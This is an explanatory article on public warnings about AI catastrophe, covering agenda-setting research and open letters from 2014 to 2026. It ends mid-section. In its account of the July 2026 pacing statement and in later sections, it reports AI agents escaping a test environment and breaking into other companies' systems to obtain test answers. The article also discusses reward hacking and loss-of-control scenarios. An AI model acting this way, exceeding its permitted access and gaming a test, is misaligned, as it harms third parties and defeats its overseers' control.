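# Technology leaders' warnings about AI risk: their influence on priorities and the charge that they distract from present harms

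## Two sets of concerns about AI, and how issues gain attention

Since 2014, well-known technologists, and later the heads and staff of the leading AI companies, have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. The term *elite statement* covers any such warning or open letter whose reach depends on the standing of the people who make or sign it. Supporters believe these statements alerted governments and scientists to a neglected danger. Critics respond with the *distraction argument*, which holds that focusing on a possible catastrophe diverts attention and money from the harm AI already causes. Judging between these views requires terms for the harms that worry people and for how issues become important in public life.

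### Existential risk and present harms

*Existential risk* from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. One scenario is a loss of control, in which engineers give a slightly wrong goal to a system far more capable than people, and nobody can stop the system from pursuing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. In another scenario, someone uses AI to design a pathogen and releases it, killing so many people that civilisation never recovers. A disaster that kills a million people is not existential in this sense if humanity recovers.

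*Present harms* are damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, fraud, surveillance, job loss and military use. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which childcare-benefit claims to check, and officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, many of them from immigrant families. Courts in the United States have used a program called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk about twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis, and statisticians have argued since then about which measure of fairness should count. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) credits investigative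 journalists with helping to bring both cases to light.

A separate research community has grown up around each concern. The *AI safety* community works mainly on keeping advanced AI controllable and aligned with human intentions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and counts human survival among its priorities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first-named author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, turned the philosophy into five engineering problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing "reward hacking" (a system scoring well through a loophole), supervising systems whose work is impractical to check in full, letting systems explore without doing damage, and keeping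 them reliable in conditions unlike their training. Safety researchers now run benchmarks, deliberately attack models to find failures, and study models' internal workings. They publish largely at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, and on web forums.

*AI ethics* is the community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed AI. It grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers look for bias in datasets and products, ask who is legally responsible when a system causes harm, and push for regulation and for giving the people affected a say. Their main meeting place is FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues), presented at the 2026 meeting in Montreal, maps the industry's influence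 over public narratives about AI and over AI regulation. A smaller conference, AIES, takes work from both communities.

Safety and ethics researchers would approach the same fault differently. If a hiring program rejected women, a safety researcher would tend to look for an objective that the engineers had specified badly. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask who chose the objective, whose interests it serves, and why the firm's past hiring data look the way they do. Still, the two groups work on related problems, since ethicists want automated decisions that people can inspect and safety researchers want to see inside opaque models. But Roytburg and Miller found that researchers from the two communities seldom write papers together, and each side has a standing complaint about the other. An engineer's objection to the distraction argument is that calls for justice or inclusion,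 however right, rarely tell anyone what to change in a model.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

People often call present harms "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these terms conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme. Writers switch between these questions, sometimes within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced AI must be before they arise.

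This confusion has led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arrival being soon. Researchers who divide concerns into two camps may also overlook topics that span both, such as the long-term effects of near-term technology. For example, simple systems already in use could entrench an inequality for generations.

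Three cases show how badly a single line from near to far fits. The placements are rough, and specialists would dispute some of them.

| Case | AI it needs | When the harm falls | How certain | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Current, often simple | Now, with effects on careers that can last decades | Well documented | Serious for each applicant, and widespread; no threat to human survival |
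| AI-assisted bioweapon | Current or somewhat better general models | Possibly soon | Disputed: it turns on how much AI adds to what an attacker could do anyway | From a failed attempt to a pandemic worse than any on record |
| Autonomous weapons | Current, with better versions in development | Now, in war | Military use is real; the effect on escalation is a matter of guesswork | From one wrongful death to a war between major powers |

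Bioweapons are hard to classify. AI safety researchers usually count them among their concerns, but an attack need not be far off. One that killed a million people next year would be neither a present harm today nor an existential catastrophe, so even the better terms, "present" and "existential", leave a gap. Autonomous weapons appear among the "near-term" issues in the literature that Prunkl and Whittlestone reviewed, although their worst outcomes are as grave as those of many issues labelled "long-term". Someone who expects very fast progress in AI will see even a loss of control as a risk only years away.

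Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the communities may be divided more by a tension between working on extreme outcomes and working on problems that are already well understood than by timing. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argued for the latter when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His reasoning was that nobody has set foot there, so nobody can work on the problem productively. Moral views also matter. Someone who believes that the worst-off come first has a reason to study AI's effects on poor or marginalised people, whatever the forecasts.

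### Agenda-setting and framing

*Agenda-setting* is influence over which issues people and institutions treat as important, as distinct from what they think about them. The idea took its modern form in a small 1972 study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They chose people who had not firmly decided how to vote, expecting them to be the most open to campaign news, and asked each of them for the two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they collected political coverage from the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all the town's political news, and sorted the voters' answers and the coverage into the same categories.

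The emphasis that voters gave each issue matched the media's emphasis almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were simply absorbing news about the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side.

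McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that these findings do not prove that the news caused voters' priorities. Voters and editors might both have been responding to the same events, especially the Vietnam War, or editors might have been covering what readers already cared about. The study also compared averages for a town with averages for the media, so it could not show that any individual voter picked up an issue from the news. It covered only a handful of main issues, which makes a very high correlation more likely. McCombs and Shaw replied that voters had almost no other way to follow a national campaign, and that other research had found sharp differences between journalists' news values and those of their audiences. The first reply is weak for issues people experience directly, such as prices or a son's draft notice, but much stronger for human extinction from AI, which nobody has experienced.

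Better causal evidence came 45 years later from an experiment reported in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017). The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets, had groups of them publish articles on approved subjects, and picked the publication dates at random, so outside events could not explain a consistent difference. They calculated that discussion of the broad policy area on Twitter rose by about 62.7 percent of a day's normal volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. The experiment shows that news can prompt public discussion. It does not show whether news changes what people rank as important for longer than a week, and Twitter posts are a poor measure of that.

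An issue can also reach the top of the agenda presented in very different ways. *Framing* is influence over which aspects of an issue people notice, such as its causes, victims or remedies. In the standard account, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a frame can do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the option with a certain outcome was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When the same outcome was described as "400 people will die", 22 percent did.

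Frames influence readers through what they leave out as much as through what they include. If a chatbot gives a user instructions for a crime, one reporter may describe a flaw in the model's training, which calls for more safety research. Another may describe a company that rushed its product to market, which calls for legal liability. Both accounts can be accurate, but a reader who sees only one may never think of the other remedy. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it, and this applies to any study that only counts words in newspapers.

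### From attention to policy

Public attention does not by itself produce a law. The most widely used explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book on the US federal government described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should address, often after a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government slowly develop proposals and discard those that are too costly or impractical. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and the national mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide.

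Timing matters because attention shifts quickly from one subject to the next, while a workable proposal can take years to develop. A solution therefore usually has to exist before the crisis that creates demand for it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most windows close before anyone has used them. Kingdon called the people who try to use them "policy entrepreneurs", who keep a favourite proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. On this account, an elite statement that only raises alarm affects the problem stream, and its effect on law depends heavily on whether somebody else has a bill ready.

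Even then the bill may fail. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes later versions of the model that add a second window, for the decision itself, in which vetoes and party numbers matter more than public alarm. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis favour the model, but in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* they report the common criticism that scholars apply it loosely and define its terms in different ways. The model is useful for describing why a law passed when it did, but much less useful for testing whether a particular open letter caused the law, since almost any outcome can be described in terms of streams.

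### Four agendas

"The agenda" can refer to several things. The news agenda consists of the subjects to which editors give space. The public agenda consists of the problems people name when pollsters ask what matters most. The government agenda appears in hearings, bills and budgets, and the research agenda appears in what scientists study and what funders pay for. Academics have tended to study these agendas separately. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner observe in *A Failure to Communicate* that media scholars concentrate on the public's agenda and policy scholars on that of policymakers.

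These agendas can move independently. Signé cites work from 2024 by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, who compared social-media discussion of AI with attention to it in the US Congress. Public attention to AI in general led policymakers' attention. When Schiff separated the topics, this held for AI's economic side but not its ethical side, even though policymakers were discussing ethics more and more. Evidence about one agenda is therefore weak evidence about the others. A warning may get a week of newspaper coverage without affecting any research grants, and a foundation may fund a field for years before newspapers cover it.

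Prominent people have unusual access to all four. Reporters consider fame newsworthy, so they may cover an old argument again when someone famous signs on to it. Prominent people also benefit from the public's unfamiliarity with AI. Allaham and colleagues note that coverage sways public opinion most readily on new technologies that people have had little chance to judge for themselves. This applies less to chatbots than it once did, but still applies just as much to superintelligence.

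Governments listen to AI companies partly because they need their technical expertise. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) attributes to these companies a "narrative power" over debate and policy, which has grown as governments lost expertise of their own over several decades. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, argue that the largest technology firms work in all of Kingdon's streams at once, while an ordinary lobby keeps to its own industry. These firms can help to define the problem, sell the solution and lobby for it. In an August 2026 article from his university, NUS in Singapore, Taeihagh adds that states are far from passive and that a public backlash can still block the companies.

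Access to the research agenda is the most unequal of the four. A company's chief executive can hire hundreds of researchers and decide what they work on, and a billionaire can endow an institute. An eminent professor who signs the same letter has no such budget and must rely on colleagues' respect and on students who choose to follow.

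## What technology leaders have said about AI risk, 2014 to 2026

The first warnings in this period were remarks by famous individuals. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to summoning a demon. He added that he leaned towards some regulatory oversight. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither man offered a proposal that anyone else could sign or carry out. The open letters of the following years did, and who signed each one depended a lot on its proposal.

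### Looking for agreement, 2015 and 2017

Hawking and Musk sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute organised four of the six collective statements compared here. It circulated its first open letter at a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and published it on 12 January. In four paragraphs, the signatories named the end of disease and poverty as possible benefits of AI and called for research on keeping AI systems safe and under control. A twelve-page attachment set out the research topics. Many concerned near-term issues, such as self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs, and the control of a superintelligence came near the end.

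Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, sought common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was damaging the field's reputation. Both groups signed. The 150 or so early signatories also included Hawking, Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They had to accept only that AI's pitfalls deserved research, not that AI might end humanity. Musk soon paid for a first round of that research.

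The institute repeated the approach in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants accepted, which left 23. Most concern research practice and values such as privacy and shared prosperity. The last few deal with advanced AI, and one calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online explainer, the supporters included heads of AI laboratories and researchers who doubt the existential risk, such as Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook. Someone who doubted the risk could still sign, because the principle on planning calls for little if the expected impact is very small.

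### Four statements, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that every important developer would join, and it urged governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Its other demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

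The dangers listed in the letter are as mixed as the remedies, ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that replace people and a loss of control over civilisation. The references include Bostrom's book on superintelligence, but also a paper on the harms of large language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who later attacked the letter. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and the drafters replied that this point had come.

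Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Russell also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates did not sign either, because he did not think that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Some of the early signatures were fake. Someone had shared the text on social media before its release, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) explained a few days later that pranksters or opponents had added people who never signed.

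Two months later another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, took the opposite approach with its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the introduction is more than twice as long as the statement. In the introduction, the organisers explain that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they want to publicise how many experts share this concern. The statement does not specify how large the risk is, who should reduce it or how.

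This time the heads of the three leading laboratories, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all signed, and TIME called the statement their most unified yet on the subject. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and whom journalists often call the godfather of AI, headed the list. Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. The organisers checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the false signatures on the March letter did not recur.

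The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published in October, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not among them at the launch, and several of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence.

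The 30-word statement left room for different readings. In Chase Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Tegmark said that experts want to ban superintelligence. In the same release, Russell said that the proposal was not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures first. The release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's own page sets a much higher bar, requiring AI to do so by a wide margin on essentially all of them.

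On 28 July 2026 employees of rival AI laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. The employees wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,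 and Meta*, stressed that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment.

Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first evening, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and nearly a quarter were anonymous. Willison (2026) found that the total had reached 1,324 by early August.

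| Statement | Organiser | Length | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and Musk, 2014 | None | Passing remarks | No specific proposal | None |
| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Four paragraphs and a 12-page attachment | More research on safe and beneficial AI | Academics, Hawking, Musk, DeepMind's founders; about 150 at first |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | 23 principles | Voluntary good practice | Heads of AI laboratories, academics, some sceptics |
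| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | About 600 words | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4, by law if necessary | Academics, Musk, heads of smaller AI firms; about 1,100 at first, later over 30,000 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | 22 words | Treat the risk as a global priority | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; hundreds of academics and others |
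| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 30 words | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Scientists, politicians, clergy, celebrities; later over 130,000 |
| Pacing statement, July 2026 | AI company employees, with Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | About 150 words | US support for developing tools to slow AI if needed | Anthropic's head, chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; about 1,300 |

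### The drafting trade-off

Anyone drafting an open letter has to choose between asking for a lot and getting signatures from the people who would have to deliver it. The two statements of 2023 are the best evidence for this, because they came two months apart and some of the same people had to decide on both. Altman criticised the March pause letter but signed the May extinction statement, and Gates did much the same. It is hard to believe that either man became so much more worried in that time. The text had changed, however, and no longer required OpenAI to stop anything.

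A short statement is easier to get signed, since every extra clause gives someone a reason to refuse, but how much the statement asks for seems to matter more. The superintelligence statement is only eight words longer than the extinction statement, yet the company heads did not sign it.

Signature totals are a poor measure of these statements' success. Anyone could sign the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, but only employees of AI companies could sign the 2026 statement, so its much smaller total does not show weaker support. The public totals are also inconsistent. One Future of Life Institute page shows 71,390 signatures for the superintelligence statement, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while another page shows 134,015. Statements that ask for little attract more senior people from the industry, though a demanding statement can still collect far more signatures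 overall.

The 2026 statement shows what drafters give up to get senior people to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, identified three choices that made it easy to sign. Its drafters asked for preparation and left the decision to intervene for later. They used the word "pacing", which sounds milder than a pause or a shutdown, and they did not spell out the full scale of the existential danger. Mowshowitz would have said more about the danger, but thought the drafters had gone about as far as they could without losing signatories.

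The signatories disagreed about pacing AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and perhaps to do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the pacing tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. A member of Congress could not tell from the list of signatories how many would back a law that slowed their employers down.

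The contrast between 2023 and 2026 does not isolate the effect of the letters' wording, though. AI progressed rapidly in the three years between them, and the Hugging Face breach occurred, so some of the people who signed in 2026 might by then have signed a stronger statement.

### What signatories of the pause letter meant

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, found that the pause letter, despite its demands, did not reveal what its signatories wanted. The two MIT students emailed 143 of its early signatories for a course project in the spring of 2023. They received 37 replies and spoke to 21 people, including professors, researchers and company heads on five continents.

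Almost none of these signatories signed the letter hoping for an actual six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. They signed to draw attention to the subject, and expected the famous names to bring it. Some hoped to push regulators to act, or to teach the public that nobody fully understands AI systems. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies a justification for being careful, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

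Most of the people interviewed worried more about present harms than about extinction. They mentioned misinformation, voice-cloning fraud, lonely people's attachment to chatbots, job losses and the power of a few large firms. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the low pay and poor psychological support of the content moderators and data workers on whom technology companies rely. Only a few shared the letter's focus on extinction. James Koppel, a programmer and software trainer who did, argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. News reports that portrayed the signatories as a group of experts predicting doom were therefore wrong about many of them.

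It is uncertain how far this applies to the other signatories. Three-quarters of those contacted did not reply, and the students had deliberately emailed extra people with links to MIT. People who wanted to distance themselves from parts of the letter may have had more reason to explain themselves to students than busy people who feared extinction. The interviews also took place in April and May, when it was already clear that no company would pause, so it was more comfortable to say that one had never expected a pause. Still, the institute conceded within days that its signatories did not all fully agree with it, and Vardi's and Baeza-Yates's objections go well beyond embarrassment about a failed request.

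### September 2026

The next major warning came from one person, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI and had signed the pacing statement in July. In the second week of September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing towards superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (2026), reported that Coxon's posts on X had been viewed more than 100 million times within days. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people was smaller, but few open letters are likely to have reached as many. Senator Bernie Sanders and the singer Sheryl Crow were among those who responded. Coxon's standing came from having worked at both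 companies and resigned from one of them.

Former colleagues backed him in public. One Anthropic researcher put at more than 10 percent the chance that AI eliminates all humans within the next decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter identified the researcher that month as Evan Hubinger, who leads some of the company's alignment research, and added that he considered current models low-risk. His figure is easy to confuse with others. Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20 percent. Amodei's better-known 25 percent is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that people survive. All of these are personal judgements, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

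In July Amodei had signed a request for the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which he published on Saturday 12 September, argued that the time had come to slow it down. He opened with what he hopes AI will achieve, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He wrote that Anthropic had always tried to combine caution with commercial success, but that recent months had convinced him this was no longer enough. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

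He gave two reasons, which Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* (2026) summarised. AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors, which could speed up development beyond human understanding. And the Hugging Face breach had shown AI agents carrying out a serious attack that nobody had authorised. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, so that outsiders can check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic would do this without waiting for the others.
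2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, although checking that the other side complies would be hard.

Each step is less certain than the one before. Anthropic can carry out the first alone, but the second depends on competitors, and possibly on changes to competition law, and the third depends on China. Amodei did not call for a moratorium, and he expected that progress would still feel fast.

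Amodei's main rivals responded within days. Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Musk endorsed the essay too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. His suggestion differs from Amodei's proposal because the systems that worry Amodei most are the ones laboratories use internally to build better systems. Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), while the American and Chinese governments were dismissive.

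Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to the proposal coming from him. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf asked why an industry in that position should be allowed to police itself. Amodei partly answered that question in November in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation and argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it.

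### Leaders who have not warned

These episodes can give the impression that technology executives in general predict catastrophe. Most have not. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only one of their chief executives who had said plainly that AI poses an existential risk. The others were mostly reassuring or silent:

- Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI.
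- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. In 2024 he was more careful, and said only that nothing his field would build in the next year came close to such a risk.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was merely processing data.
- Tim Cook of Apple, when a television interviewer asked him about extinction in 2023, called for regulation and did not address the question.
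- Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders in 2024 about AI's benefits and left extinction out. The company's founder, Jeff Bezos, had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped.

The position of Google's Sundar Pichai is less clear. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology it was developing, but the broadcast then cut to a narrator who applied the remark to disinformation and fake images. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has used the word "existential" more loosely, to mean a great many people being harmed or killed.

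The warnings come mostly from companies whose founders set out to build human-level AI, and even there they vary from year to year. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he did not think people would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the most specific danger he mentioned was upheaval in the job market. By the summer of 2026 his position had changed again. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach he said society might need the industry to slow down while society adapted.

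Staff opinion is also less uniform than the July statement suggests. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, divided each company's signatories by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because the signatories from Google include people outside DeepMind. The employees who did not sign are not all opponents, since some may never have seen the statement or may have worried about their employer's reaction. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff.

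Some leading scientists reject the warning outright. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, has called the idea of AI threatening humanity preposterous. He argues that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate, that engineers will build in safeguards as they did with aircraft, and that language models are too poor at planning and at understanding the physical world to be dangerous in this way. The July breach is evidence against the last point, because OpenAI's models found an unknown software flaw and got through several systems to reach their goal. It is weaker evidence against his point about domination, because the models were only trying to score well on a test. But the fear of losing control has never depended on AI having a wish to dominate, which Bostrom's paperclip machine also lacks.

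LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. Seven months later the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing statement and commented that AI was advancing at a rate society might not be ready for.

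## Why company leaders warn about their own products

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledged that supporting regulation and warning about AI get Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The suspicion is understandable, because a chief executive who says his product might kill everyone but keeps building it seems either to be insincere or to be behaving very badly. Commentators have offered five explanations: sincere belief, advertising, a wish for favourable regulation, a wish to shift blame onto machines, and the personal rewards for people who quit and speak out. Several of these could apply to the same person.

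### Sincere belief

Someone can think that AI may destroy humanity and still build it, if they expect others to build it anyway and believe their own company will make the outcome safer. Amodei calls his version of this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is workable and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes its rivals to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. He rejects the idea that the odds of AI turning out well are fixed. He also admits that a company has to be near the front of the field to influence others, and that being there speeds up the whole field.

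Some people with no reason to flatter the companies accept that their leaders' fear is sincere. Max von Thun, who campaigns against concentrated corporate power at the Open Markets Institute, described many of these views as "very genuinely held" in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the warnings are a public-relations stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

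The weaker part of the belief is that the developer's own company makes AI safer. Unlike the idea that AI is dangerous, this is a very comfortable thing for a developer to think, and it lets them get rich. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei promises to stop if safe development proves impossible, but does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong.

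### Advertising and "criti-hype"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) names the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as the best-known writers to apply the idea to AI. Bender and Hanna see language models as an elaborate form of autocomplete, so in their view describing the models as a threat to humanity makes them sound more capable than they are.

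Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a statement can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not". His argument does not depend on the warnings being false or insincere. AI companies spend enormous sums on an unproven business model and have to persuade investors that the technology is worth it. Describing AI as powerful enough to end civilisation suggests that it can also handle routine office work. Serazio adds that similar warnings in the 2023 pause letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares when the warnings resumed.

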